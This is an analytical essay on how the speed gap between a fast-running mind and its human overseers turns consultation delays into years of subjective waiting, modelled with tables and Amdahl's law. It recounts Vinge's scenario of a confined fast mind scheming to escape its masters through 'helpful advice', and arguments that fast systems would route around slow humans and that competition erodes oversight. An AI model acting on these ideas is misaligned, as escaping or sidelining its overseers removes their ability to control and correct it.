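# What it costs a fast-running mind to consult the slower humans it answers to

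## What does it mean for a mind to run faster than the people it answers to?

Several writers on the future of computing expect minds that think much as humans do, only many times faster. Such a mind could still answer to ordinary people, who might own it or employ it, or whose wishes it might care about. It would put some decisions to them before it acted, and they would reply at human pace. If the mind runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, and its overseers need a one-day meeting to settle a question, the mind lives through a thousand days while they meet, or about two years and nine months.

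*Calendar time* is time on an ordinary clock. An hour of *subjective time* is the amount of thinking an ordinary human does in one calendar hour. The *speedup*, written s, is the number of subjective hours the mind lives through in one calendar hour.

Subjective time in this sense is different from how long something seems to take. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the difference with a stimulant drug. The drug may make an afternoon feel longer, but the brain's basic computations probably run at about their usual speed, so the rate of subjective time hardly changes. At a speedup of 1,000, by contrast, a mind has 17 minutes of thinking time in each second on the clock. The definition applies whether or not the mind feels anything, so a fast mind with no experiences would still have had time for nearly three years of thinking by the end of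 the meeting.

The *principal* is the person or body the mind acts for and consults. The *consultation latency*, L, is the calendar time from asking the principal a question to receiving a usable answer. It includes the time before anyone reads the question, the time spent finding a date when everyone can meet, and a second round if the first answer is unclear. A committee or ministry may well be slower as a principal than any of its members. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, remarks that companies, governments and academic fields seem slow next to the people in them. The *subjective wait* is the delay measured in the fast mind's own time, and equals s times L.

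A *blocking question* is one the mind needs answered before it can continue the work that depends on the answer. Some questions block more work than others. An architect who asks the client to choose between brick and stone can keep drawing floor plans while waiting, but one who asks whether to build on this plot at all can do much less. If the client takes a day to reply, either architect can probably find enough other work to fill the time. At a speedup of 1,000, they would need nearly three years' worth.

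### Where the idea comes from

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) used slow overseers to argue against the proposal that people could lock up a superhuman machine and safely use what it produced. If you were confined to your house with only a thin data link to masters who thought "one million times slower than you", he argued, then over some years of your own time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set you free. At that ratio, five years of the prisoner's planning would take less than three minutes of the masters' time.

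Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running at higher speed "weakly superhuman". He doubted that speed alone would make a better kind of mind, since a thousand years of a dog's thinking might never yield one human insight. He also guessed that a weakly superhuman entity would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks at his ratio is more than fifty thousand subjective years. The masters' slowness helps Vinge's prisoner, who wants to escape, but it hinders a mind that wants its masters' answer, because the wait is so much longer in the mind's own time.

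Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gave the idea its usual name, *speed superintelligence*: an intellect that does what a human intellect can do, but faster. His simplest example is a copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times it would get through a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. He also has the faster-than-human observer watch a friend's dropped teacup sink toward the carpet for several hours. (That is a little generous. A cup takes just under half a second to fall a metre, which at ten thousand times comes to about an hour and a quarter.)

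The most detailed account comes from the economist Hanson (2016), whose *The Age of Em* describes a society made up mostly of *emulations*, or "ems", with ordinary humans living comfortably at its margins. To make an em, engineers would scan a particular person's brain and run a model with the same connections on a computer, so that the result had that person's habits and style. Ems can run at different speeds, and Hanson expects the typical one to be a "kilo-em", which runs at 1,000 times human speed. The thousandfold case is therefore close to the middle of his forecast, and the millionfold case of Vinge and Bostrom is near the top of the range he thinks affordable.

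### Why such speeds look possible

The fastest observed neurons fire about a thousand times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, a half-millionth of the speed of light. Bostrom and Yudkowsky cite these speeds to argue that it should be physically possible to build a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one without shrinking it or rewriting its software. A subjective year would then pass every 31 seconds.

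That is a claim about physics, and whether anyone would pay for the speed is a separate question. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise in proportion to its speed, probably up to at least a million times human speed. This is because the brain relies on a vast number of slow cells working in parallel, and an electronic circuit is so much faster than a neuron that one circuit can emulate many neurons in turn. To double the em's speed, an engineer assigns each circuit half as many neurons and buys twice as many circuits. This method works until the neurons can't be divided up any further. Past that point, extra speed has to come from faster circuits, and each gain costs more than the last, up to a maximum speed of perhaps a billion times human speed that can't be exceeded at any price.

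Within the range where cost is proportional to speed, a mind running twice as fast costs about twice as much per calendar hour but does twice the thinking, so an hour of thought costs about the same at either speed. It may even cost slightly less for the faster mind. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains Hanson's reasoning with two emulations, one running twice as fast as the other. The faster one needs about twice the computing power but only the same memory, since it has the same brain to store. If this is right, anyone in a hurry has good reason to buy speed and little reason to stop at a factor of ten.

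### How far the doubts reach

A chip's clock speed is a poor guide to how fast an AI thinks, as Erdil (2024) shows in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post on the forum LessWrong. People often infer a large speedup because a chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, while neurons fire between one and a hundred times a second. But a single tick accomplishes nothing useful. On the A100, a common AI chip, even a tiny matrix multiplication (the basic operation of a neural network) took about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to use the chip well took about 100. A typical language model had to do about 200 of these larger multiplications in a row to produce one token (a word or part of a word). That takes 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second, which is not far from the pace at which people read.

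Reading speed is a lenient standard for the human side, though. Speedup is defined by how long a human would need to do the same work, which here is producing text. A comment under the post estimates that a quick typist produces about one word a second and the model perhaps 20, so the sceptic's own figures give a speedup of around 20. The same comment estimates that machines multiply large numbers faster than humans by ten or more powers of ten. An emulation would have the same speedup on every task because it does everything the way a human does, but for any other kind of machine the speedup depends on the task.

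The figure of 50 tokens a second is also out of date. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, a 2025 essay by the writer Gwern, cites a model running at 1,500 tokens a second on chips from the company Cerebras, thirty times as fast. The essay lists further ways to cut the delay, including shorter chains of written reasoning and chips with one model permanently wired in. It guesses that together these might cut the time for one programming task from 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds, though nobody has yet combined them. It is harder to dispute that no law of nature limits a mind to the pace of human thought.

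In the replies to Erdil, an engineer who works on AI chips roughly estimated that a network could run one to two million times faster than a brain if every connection had its own multiplier in silicon. A network of 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100, the Nvidia chip used as the yardstick. Another participant objected that light needs time to cross so much material. A single slab with a million billion multipliers would be over a kilometre wide, and its clock could tick at most 300,000 times a second, about 300 times the rate the engineer had assumed for the brain. The engineer proposed spreading the work over thousands of smaller chips, which avoids the shared clock, but signals would still take time to travel. On this evidence, a speedup in the hundreds would require much less from future hardware than a speedup of a million, which depends on everything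 going right at once.

Buyers may also prefer better answers to faster ones. Bigger models tend to give better answers more slowly, and many users have accepted the wait for difficult work. One guess in this debate, which its own proponent called speculative, is that for the most important decisions buyers will settle within a factor of 10 to 100 of human pace and use the rest of their hardware to improve quality. The usual reply is that an economy that doubles in size every few weeks could not run on minds that slow. Competition may also lead rivals to pay for speed that neither would have wanted alone. Gwern points to high-frequency trading, where being a nanosecond faster can win most of the trades. Which of these pressures is stronger probably varies with the kind of work.

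No one has yet built a brain emulation. Biologists have had the full wiring diagram of the nematode worm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades, but a faithful emulation of even that animal is still out of reach. According to a sceptical assessment from 2026, a human emulation on current technology would need between 10,000 and 40,000 H100-class chips and run at no more than about five times human speed. Its speed is limited because all the chips must exchange updates after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated brain activity. At a hundredfold speedup they would have one microsecond to do this, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and come back, and adding chips would not help. This is evidence against the rule that cost rises only in proportion to speed, at least for present kinds of hardware, though Hanson has in mind hardware specialised for the task. According to the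 same assessment, emulations will probably arrive later than purpose-built AI and are unlikely ever to compete with it for ordinary mental work.

If that is right, the fast minds people deal with will mostly be something other than emulations. The wait depends only on s and L, not on what the mind is made of, but it varies greatly depending on which speed forecast is right. A one-day meeting lasts ten subjective days at a speedup of 10 and a little over three months at 100, so even under the cautious forecasts the delay would disrupt most human projects.

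### A faster mind and more minds

Another way to get a thousand days of thinking out of one calendar day is to run a thousand minds at ordinary speed. Bostrom's book treats this as a separate form of superintelligence, called *collective* superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5* summarizes it as many smaller intellects that do best at work that can be split into parts and done side by side. Much of the output of present AI systems comes from running in parallel like this. Erdil's limit of 50 tokens a second applied to each chain of text, but the same chips could work on many chains at once.

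For consultation the two arrangements are very different. Suppose a thousand ordinary-speed minds put a question to their principals and get the answer a day later. Each of them has waited one day. If the question blocked all of them, they have lost a thousand days of labour between them, exactly as much as one mind at a speedup of 1,000 would have lost. But no single one of them has had to carry a half-finished piece of work in its head for two years and nine months, or to find that much else to do. Adding minds multiplies the labour that a delay can hold up, and only speed stretches the delay itself for each mind. (Whether a fast mind must stay awake through that stretch, or can simply stop until the answer comes, is a separate question.)

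People can't always use many minds in place of a fast one. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding one fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. A fast mind is therefore worth having for work that can't be divided. Each step of such work also tends to depend on the one before, so a mind that needs an answer before it can continue has little else it can usefully do while it waits.

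## How long does a human check-in last for the fast mind?

The table below gives the subjective wait, s times L, for delays from a minute to a week. Results are rounded and assume a 365-day year.

| Speedup | Answer in 1 minute | Answer in 1 hour | Answer in 1 day | Answer in 1 week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 10 hours | 10 days | 10 weeks |
| 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 4.2 days | 3.3 months | 1.9 years |
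| 1,000 | 17 hours | 6 weeks | 2.7 years | 19 years |
| 10,000 | 1 week | 1.1 years | 27 years | 192 years |
| 100,000 | 10 weeks | 11 years | 274 years | 1,920 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 years | 114 years | 2,740 years | 19,200 years |

For a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human, a one-minute wait for a human's reply lasts about 17 hours, and a one-week wait lasts about 19 years. A one-minute wait at a speedup of a million and a one-week wait at a speedup of 100 both last about 1.9 years.

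Ordinary delays become very long on this scale. If the mind sends a question at five on Friday afternoon and someone opens it at nine on Monday morning, 64 hours pass. At a speedup of 1,000, the mind waits 7.3 years before anyone starts to think about the answer. The table counts nights as well as days, but a full-time job takes a person only about 2,000 hours a year. A mind that never rested could therefore fit twelve years of full-time work into the 24,000 hours it experiences during a one-day wait.

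### Inside a one-day meeting

People spend much of a "one-day meeting" doing other things. Suppose the mind runs at 1,000 times human speed, sends its question at six in the evening and receives the reply at six the next evening. The timetable below is hypothetical, and it is fast for a committee.

| Stage | Calendar time | Subjective wait at 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody is at work (6 pm to 8 am) | 14 hours | 583 days |
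| Members read the papers | 1 hour | 42 days |
| Members talk | 8 hours | 333 days |
| Members vote | 30 minutes | 21 days |
| The secretary writes and sends the reply | 30 minutes | 21 days |

The talk takes 333 days. More than half of the 2.7 years passes while the members are at home. A night shift would eliminate this overnight wait, but quicker thinkers on the committee would not shorten it.

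Assuming an overnight wait is also too optimistic, because most committees have to find a date first. If the first free one is a week away, the mind waits another 19 years. Time zones make the search harder, since two offices eight hours apart that both work from nine to five have no working hours in common. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the End of Territorial Time* cites a study of one international firm where, even before the pandemic, over 40% of meetings fell outside normal business hours for at least one person. The alternative was presumably often to meet on a later date.

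The computing concept of a *critical path* helps show what could be cut from a check-in without anyone thinking faster. A job's critical path is the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the effects of ever faster computing, writes that extra processors cannot shorten it. He notes that when engineers debug software that interacts with people, the human can be the slow critical path however fast the program runs.

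The committee's chain includes the night only because of how the committee staffs itself. Most of the half-hour for the reply could also be removed if the mind drafted a "yes" letter and a "no" letter in advance and the chair picked one. Without those two stages, the chain takes 9.5 hours, which is 396 subjective days, or about thirteen months.

The mind can also shorten the reading. If members read 250 words a minute, a 250-word page takes them one minute, which is 17 hours for the mind. Cutting a page the members don't need therefore saves the mind time if the cutting takes it less than 17 hours. The discussion is harder to shorten, because people have to hear objections and sometimes change their minds at human speed. Halving the eight hours of talk would save the mind five and a half months, but it would still wait more than seven months.

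### Conversation across speeds

Live conversation becomes impractical at speedups well below 1,000. A person who speaks 150 words a minute produces a word every 0.4 seconds. At a speedup of 10, the mind waits four seconds for each word, at 100 it waits 40 seconds, and at 1,000 almost seven minutes. At a million, each word takes more than four and a half days.

Today's voice assistants give some idea of how small a delay disrupts a conversation, although in their case the machine is slower than the human. *Ultra Instinct* (2025), an essay about AI systems that react at human speed, says that large voice models take 500 to 1,000 milliseconds to respond after the user stops speaking. It compares talking to them to phoning a friend with bad reception. People slow down for the machine by typing and waiting their turn.

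A fast mind has the same trouble with people. Humans can react in as little as 150 milliseconds in some conditions, according to *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a LessWrong essay about minds that run at electronic speeds. That delay would feel like half a second to a mind running at a little over three times human speed, and like a full second at seven times. If fast minds are about as impatient as people who use voice assistants, live conversation starts to annoy them somewhere between those two speeds. This estimate is lenient, because a considered answer takes longer to begin than a reaction. A mind at 10 times human speed might still put up with awkward conversation for a human friend, but at 100 times it is hard to see why any mind would listen to speech as it arrived.

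The person could write instead of speaking, but that takes longer. At one word a second, a 150-word answer takes two and a half minutes to type and one minute to say. For a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human, the typed answer takes 42 subjective hours and the spoken one 17. But the mind can do something else while the person types, then read the whole message at once. The best arrangement is probably for the person to speak and for a program to pass the mind a finished transcript.

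Writing does lose one advantage of conversation, where people can clear up a misunderstanding in seconds by asking "do you mean the first plan or the second?" If a mind running at 1,000 times human speed has to ask that after a one-day committee meeting, and the committee needs another day to answer, the mind's wait grows from 2.7 years to five and a half. When a committee member asks the mind what it meant, there is no noticeable delay, because the mind has more than eight minutes to think in half a second. So it is much better for the members to question the mind during the meeting than for the mind to question them afterwards.

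Humans notice very little of this. The mind's replies seem immediate and thoughtful, so a principal could easily leave a pleasant ten-minute conversation unaware that it had lasted a week for the mind.

### Distance matters much less than people do

Signal travel time also seriously limits conversation between very fast minds. Henson (2012), in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, took two subjective seconds as the longest round trip that still allows a conversation like a telephone call. At a speedup of a million, that is two microseconds of real time, in which light travels 600 metres, so the speakers can be at most 300 metres apart. Henson concluded that fast populations would crowd into spheres a few hundred metres across, which they would sink in the deep ocean for cooling.

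Under Hanson's stricter test, the signal delay should be shorter than the speakers' reaction time. Minds running at 1,000 times human speed could then be at most 15 kilometres apart. This limit shrinks in proportion to speed, so minds running at a million times human speed would have to be within 15 metres of one another.

Signal delay matters little when a human has to answer. If the principal sits 300 metres from a mind running at a million times human speed, the signal's round trip takes two subjective seconds. The quickest human reaction takes 42 subjective hours, and a mouse click to approve a request, which takes about half a second, lasts nearly six subjective days. At 1,000 times human speed, the usual network delay of 200 to 300 milliseconds between distant parts of the world lasts three to five subjective minutes, while a one-day meeting lasts 2.7 subjective years. Moving the mind's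 computer into the principals' own building would save only those few minutes. A principal would have to live about twice as far away as Pluto before the signal's round trip took as long as the meeting.

Henson's larger worry was that long delays break communities apart. He points out that Magellan's expedition was out of touch for three years, about as long as a one-day meeting would last for a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* similarly argues that where new ideas arise faster than they can spread, dialects grow into separate languages and groups drift apart. In *Henson On Ems*, Hanson replied to Henson that history gives this little support. People maintained integrated cultures when messages took weeks, and many distinct cultures survive today although their members can talk to each other without much delay.

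The reply works well for short consultations. At a speedup of 1,000, half an hour on the clock is about three subjective weeks, so principals who answered within that time would be no more remote than correspondents within a single culture once were. But principals who need a day, which is nearly three subjective years, are in the position of Magellan's backers, who heard nothing and could change nothing until a ship came home.

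### Why fast minds would talk mostly to each other

If a mismatch in speed makes conversation this awkward, minds that often talk to each other have good reason to run at the same speed. Hanson infers that emulations would settle on a few standard speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below it, and that cities might divide into regions by speed. By the estimate above, live talk becomes annoying at a ratio slightly below eight. An emulation that needs to meet a faster colleague can temporarily move to faster hardware, but a human principal can't.

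By the same reasoning, emulations that often talk to humans would stay near human speed. Part of the argument is about cost and goes back to *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994), which calls emulations "uploads". Newcomers to most jobs learn mainly by watching and working with colleagues. The first uploads would have mostly human colleagues and would manage physical processes designed for human pace, so a large speedup might not be worth the price of the hardware. Communities that standardised on higher speeds would become economical later, as uploads came to make up more of the economy.

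The size of the problem therefore depends on the kind of work. An emulation that advises human clients all day would probably run at a speed where a one-day delay is a nuisance. Minds running at 1,000 times human speed would tend to be those whose work seldom involves humans. They would rarely need to consult a principal, but when they did, the wait would be very long for them. A mind that needs no human help with its work can still need human permission for a decision, and Hanson's argument gives it no reason to slow down the rest of the time.

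Sandberg says the slowest participant in an interaction sets its speed, which he thinks may encourage fast systems to talk mostly to each other and limit their contact with humans. He says milder versions of this are already common, as when organisations sideline people who are slow to respond and engineers minimise requests to slow subsystems. He doesn't try to measure how strong the temptation would be, but the arithmetic suggests it would be considerable. A committee of minds running at 1,000 times human speed could hold an eight-hour meeting in 29 seconds. In the day the human principals took to reply, a fast mind could attend 3,000 such meetings. Its colleagues might give excellent advice, and might even predict the principals' decision correctly, but they could not give permission on the principals' behalf unless the principals had already authorised them to.

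## How much of the speed advantage do check-ins use up?

If a mind has one subjective year of work to do, and its principals want to approve the plan for each subjective month before it starts that month, it has to consult them twelve times. Suppose each answer takes one calendar day and the mind gets nothing done while it waits. At a speedup of 1,000, the work takes 8.8 hours of clock time and the waiting takes twelve days. The mind finishes after 12.4 days and spends 97% of that time idle. A human with the same work and the same principals would spend about 3% of the time waiting.

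For the general rule, write W for the amount of work, in subjective time, and n for the number of questions. The work takes W/s of calendar time and the waiting takes nL, so the whole job takes W/s + nL. The *effective speedup* is the subjective work the mind completes per unit of calendar time once the waiting counts:

effective speedup = W / (W/s + nL) = s / (1 + sc)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by W/s gives the second form, where c = nL/W. This is the *consultation burden*, the calendar time the mind spends waiting per unit of subjective work. In the example, twelve one-day answers per subjective year make c equal to 12/365, or about 0.033. As s grows, the working time approaches zero but the waiting time stays the same, so the effective speedup can never exceed 1/c. In the example, that limit is about 30.

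| Speedup | Working | Waiting | Whole job | Effective speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 365 days | 12 days | 377 days | 0.97 |
| 10 | 36.5 days | 12 days | 48.5 days | 7.5 |
| 100 | 3.7 days | 12 days | 15.7 days | 23 |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 12 days | 12.4 days | 29.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 12 days | 12.0 days | 30.4 |

Nobody has measured these figures. They come from the formula, which assumes that the committee takes a day however fast the mind runs, that the questions come one after another, and that a given amount of work always raises the same number of questions.

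Raising the mind's speed from 10 to 100 saves almost 33 days, but a thousandfold increase from 1,000 to a million saves less than nine hours. If the committee answered in half a day instead, the job would finish six days sooner at any speed in the table.

A mind loses half its speed when it waits for as long as it works, which happens when s equals 1/c. In the example, that is a speedup of only about 30. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human does a subjective year of work in 8.8 hours, so to keep half its speed it can wait at most 8.8 hours in total for answers from its principals. With twelve questions, that allows 44 minutes each, including the time before anyone opens the message. To keep 90% of its speed, it would need each answer in about five minutes. At a speedup of a million, keeping even half would leave the principals 2.6 seconds per question, enough time for a person to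 read perhaps ten words.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers faced the same kind of constraint in the 1960s. Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, disagreed with engineers who believed that single computers had reached their limits and that progress would have to come from many processors working together. He pointed out that about 40% of the instructions a computer executed in ordinary use were "housekeeping", the work of managing data, and that this share had hardly changed in ten years. The housekeeping seemed to be sequential, with each step waiting for the one before, so extra processors would not speed it up. He thought a machine built for one purpose might halve the housekeeping but was very unlikely to cut it to a third.

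From this he concluded that many processors could raise a computer's output to at most five to seven times the sequential rate. Halving the housekeeping would leave 20% of the original work, so the job could run at most five times as fast, even if everything else took no time. Cutting the housekeeping to a third would leave about 13% and allow a factor of 7.5, which is presumably near where his upper figure comes from. Amdahl also concluded that engineers waste their effort on parallel speed unless they improve sequential speed by nearly as much.

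Amdahl's paper contains no equations. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) gives the formula now known as Amdahl's law. If f is the sequential share of a job and N is the number of processors, the job runs 1 / (f + (1 − f)/N) times as fast as on one processor, and this can never exceed 1/f. With 1,024 processors, even a 1% sequential share limits the speedup to 91 times, and a 4% share limits it to 24.

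Amdahl's law also applies to a mind that consults humans, with the mind's speedup as N and the waiting as the sequential part. For a human who works for 365 days and waits for twelve, the waiting is 3.2% of the total, so the ceiling on the speedup is 31.4. The earlier ceiling was 30.4 because the effective speedup is relative to a human who works without interruption, while the speedup in Amdahl's law is relative to a human who also stops to ask.

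*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives a more everyday example. A shopping trip takes three hours, two on horseback and one in the store. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes but doesn't shorten the time in the store, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast, and no vehicle could make it more than three times as fast.

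According to the same page, minds running at 10,000 times human speed would notice such a bottleneck and try to reduce it. They might think harder about data they already had, or find a quicker test that was nearly as reliable. This is a fair reply when the mind needs information. An architect with years to study a client's letters may well work out whether the client would prefer brick or stone. These methods help much less when the mind needs permission, which it can't get by correctly guessing what the humans would say.

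Something like this ceiling has already appeared in ordinary software work. *When AI builds itself*, a report published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, says that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, most of it written by its own model, Claude. The report warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. Human code review then became a new bottleneck, which the report describes as a sign of Amdahl's law. Companies can raise the ceiling by consulting people less. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates that human staff at Anthropic now review about 0.0001% of what its AI agents do, or less.

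### Questions that follow the calendar

Gustafson thought people were misusing Amdahl's argument. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues had run three physics programs on 1,024 processors and measured speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 times. The sequential share was 0.4 to 0.8%, and Amdahl's formula would allow speedups of only roughly 110 to 200 times for programs like that. Gustafson explained that the formula assumes the job stays the same size, whereas people who get a bigger computer usually give it a bigger problem. The parallel part of the work then grows with the machine, but sequential chores such as loading the program take about as long as before.

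The consulting mind can also avoid a ceiling on its output if its questions depend on the calendar instead of on the work. If the principals hold one approval meeting per calendar month, however much the mind has done since the last one, it waits for twelve days in each calendar year and works for the other 353. At a speedup of 1,000, it completes 967 subjective years of work in that time, and a mind twice as fast would complete twice as much. But principals who used to approve a plan for one month of work would now be approving a plan for about 80 subjective years of it at each meeting.

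Which pattern is more realistic depends on where questions come from. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, treats a task as a long series of decisions, some of them new enough to the AI that it can't reliably guess what the human wants. If these make up a constant share of decisions, a task twice as long takes twice as much human effort. In simulations where 30% of decisions were new, a more capable AI cut the human effort by more than half, but the effort still grew in proportion to the task's length. Liang admits that this is close to "bookkeeping", because the assumptions already contain the result. The model is therefore better evidence of what happens if the share of new decisions is constant than of whether it is constant in practice.

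For an emulation the assumption seems reasonable, at least within a single project. Running a mind faster teaches it nothing about its principals, so an emulation at 1,000 starts with the same doubts it would have at 10. But it might learn their preferences and ask less often in the tenth year of a project than in the first. Liang thinks such learning is the most likely way for the model to fail. If it happened, c would fall over a long project and the ceiling would rise.

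### Thirty-four times slower, thirty times faster

A mind running at 1,000 times human speed does a year's worth of human work in 8.8 hours if it never asks a question. If it asks twelve, the same work takes 12.4 days, about 34 times as long. A human would take a year, so the mind that asks is still about 30 times faster than the human.

Both comparisons are correct, but they suit different decisions. Someone deciding whether to make the mind ask should use the factor of 34, because that is how much the requirement slows the job. A client choosing between the mind with its committee and a human expert should use the factor of 30, because that is how much faster the mind is even with check-ins. As minds get faster, the first factor grows while the second barely changes. At a speedup of a million, asking makes the job almost 33,000 times slower, but the consulting mind is still about 30 times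 faster than the human expert.

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* discusses a room from a Japanese cartoon in which a year passes for every day outside. If a company sent its programmers into the room, it would get a year's worth of improvements back the next day, but somebody would still have to test them in the real world, review them and send them to customers. The essay notes that as a human's tools get faster, the human's share of the total time approaches 100%. That can make the human look like the only source of delay, even when the pair finishes much sooner than the human could alone.

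### Can a very fast mind afford to ask?

The people waiting for the result lose the same twelve days to consultation however fast the mind runs. In the mind's own time, those days amount to 120 days of work at a speedup of 10, 33 years at 1,000 and 33,000 years at a million. But each increase in speed still gets people the result sooner, if only by a few hours at the top of the range. A principal who could accept the delay at a speedup of 10 is therefore no worse off at a million.

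The lost work costs money if the mind's computer stands idle. If hardware costs rise in proportion to speed, as Hanson assumes, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed costs as much per calendar day as a thousand minds at human speed. Counting one day of human-speed hardware as one unit, the work itself costs 365 units at any speed. Each idle day costs s units at a speedup of s, so the whole job, with its 12 idle days, costs 365 + 12s units. That is 485 units at a speedup of 10, about 1,600 at 100 and about 12,400 at 1,000.

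A buyer who moved from 100 to 1,000 would therefore pay almost eight times as much to finish 3.3 days earlier. Unless the hardware could be used for other work during the waits, most buyers with these principals would probably settle for a slower mind, which would save money and let them keep all twelve questions.

### When the lost work matters

The twelve days spent waiting for answers can determine whether the mind meets a deadline. If the result is due in ten days, the consulting mind will miss the date at any speed. If it is due in thirteen days, a speedup of 365 is just enough, and if it is due in sixty, a speedup of 8 will do. Many practical deadlines work like thresholds. Sandberg gives the example of car navigation, where people need a route within minutes. Once computers could plan one that quickly, further speed was convenient but no longer changed much. For a job due in two months,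 it makes no practical difference that a mind at 1,000 could have finished within a day without check-ins.

Other work has no deadline but is worth more the earlier it is finished. Sandberg reports Bostrom's argument that a discovery is worth only what people gain by having the answer sooner. Suppose human researchers would find a certain cure in a year. A mind that never asks finds it 364.6 days earlier, and one that consults finds it 352.6 days earlier. If every day counts equally, asking loses about 3% of the benefit, even though it makes the job 34 times slower. But if the disease kills a hundred people a day, 1,200 more people die during the twelve-day delay, and the principals would have to believe that their answers were worth those lives.

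That calculation covers a single project. If another equally valuable project is always ready to start, the mind that never asks does 1,000 subjective years of work in a calendar year and the consulting mind does 29.5, so the loss is close to the full factor of 34. But few employers are likely to have a thousand years of equally valuable work, and Sandberg notes that a large enough increase in supply would lower the price of the mind's output. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* suggests that a hedge fund might pay millions for a year's head start, but that mathematics is mostly not competitive or urgent enough to justify the expense.

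How much a twelve-day wait matters also depends on how fast everything else is changing. An economy that grows by 3% a year grows by about 0.1% in twelve days. If emulations made the economy double every three weeks, it would grow by almost half while the committee deliberated. Hanson, writing on his blog Overcoming Bias, expects people to choose faster emulations for projects that would otherwise take a substantial part of the economy's doubling time. In such an economy, even the people answering would consider a one-day answer slow.

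Asking can be an even bigger disadvantage when there is a rival. A rival that never asks finishes the example job in 11.8 days at only 31 times human speed, sooner than a mind that consults could at any speed. In some contests a far smaller lead is enough to win. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, describes a study by Budish, Cramton and Shim of brief mismatches between the prices of related investments. The median mismatch lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but was just as profitable to whoever traded on it first. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that the most common trading race now lasts 5 to 10 millionths of a second, so no human could approve each trade. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines competition having a similar effect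 across business and government. In his hypothetical story, overseers check carefully at first, then relax after months without a mistake, and those who don't relax lose to bolder rivals. The story is most convincing where a short delay loses most of the prize. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that organisations may hand decisions to AI mainly because they expect their adversaries to do so. If both sides keep asking equally often, extra speed soon stops helping either of them, and the side whose committee answers faster usually wins.

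## Does the fast mind have to sit through the wait?

The calculations so far assume that the mind gets nothing done while its principals deliberate. A human running at high speed might have little choice about that. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* imagines such a human in a room from a cartoon, where a year passes for every day outside. The door opens once per outside day, and nothing goes in or out between openings. If a researcher's only hard drive fails in the first week, he waits 51 weeks for another. A project can stall for just as long for lack of a fact that one email would supply. Small groups also tend to follow a wrong idea for months when no outsider objects, and everyone comes out a year older. The essay concludes that the room would be surprisingly little use.

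An emulation running at 365 times human speed is in a different position. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* points out that it can send messages, rely on the outside world's power plants and factories, switch to another task, or slow itself down, and that it doesn't grow old.

An emulation that can send messages at any time may still have a longer subjective wait than someone in the chamber, who can ask only when the door opens. The person in the chamber waits half a year on average for the door, then walks out and waits one ordinary day for the committee's answer. The emulation can ask at once, but if the answer takes a day, it waits a full subjective year. Its subjective wait is shorter only if its principals reply within about twelve hours. By the calendar, the emulation gets its answer sooner, one day after thinking of the question, compared with an average of a day and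 a half for the person in the chamber.

Outside suppliers spare the emulation from having to stock everything in advance, though a next-day delivery still takes a subjective year. Not ageing matters more as the waits add up. At a speedup of 1,000, twelve one-day answers take 33 subjective years, which is most of a human career, but an emulation could live through them and still be fit for work. Only slowing down and switching tasks, however, change what the mind has to do during the wait.

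### Stopping or slowing down

When the mind can't continue without an answer, the simplest option is to stop. If the operators save its state and restart it when the reply arrives, it experiences no wait, though the job still takes just as long by the calendar.

A paused mind also takes up memory, but that probably uses very little of the budget. Grace describes Hanson's estimate of the lowest speed at which anyone would run an emulation, which is roughly where its memory costs as much as its computing. Hanson put that speed between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. Storing a mind would therefore cost about a ten-billionth as much as running it at human speed, or a millionth as much at the top of Hanson's range.

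Keeping a paused mind ready to restart instantly takes up memory that active minds could use. Some present AI agents already pause for human approval before they send an email or change a file. In *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales*, Choi and Joshi (2026) measured how these pauses affect a server running a language model on four H100 chips. The server can keep a paused agent's working state (what the model has computed from the text so far) in the chips' fast memory. When it had to hold 72 paused agents there, it completed 41% fewer requests from active ones. When it discarded the state and recomputed it later, an agent took about 0.7 seconds to start responding instead of 0.07, which hardly matters after a half-hour wait for a human. Choi and Joshi calculated that moving the state to cheaper memory is worthwhile for waits longer than about one second. Their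 waiting times were synthetic, but any realistic human approval takes longer than a second.

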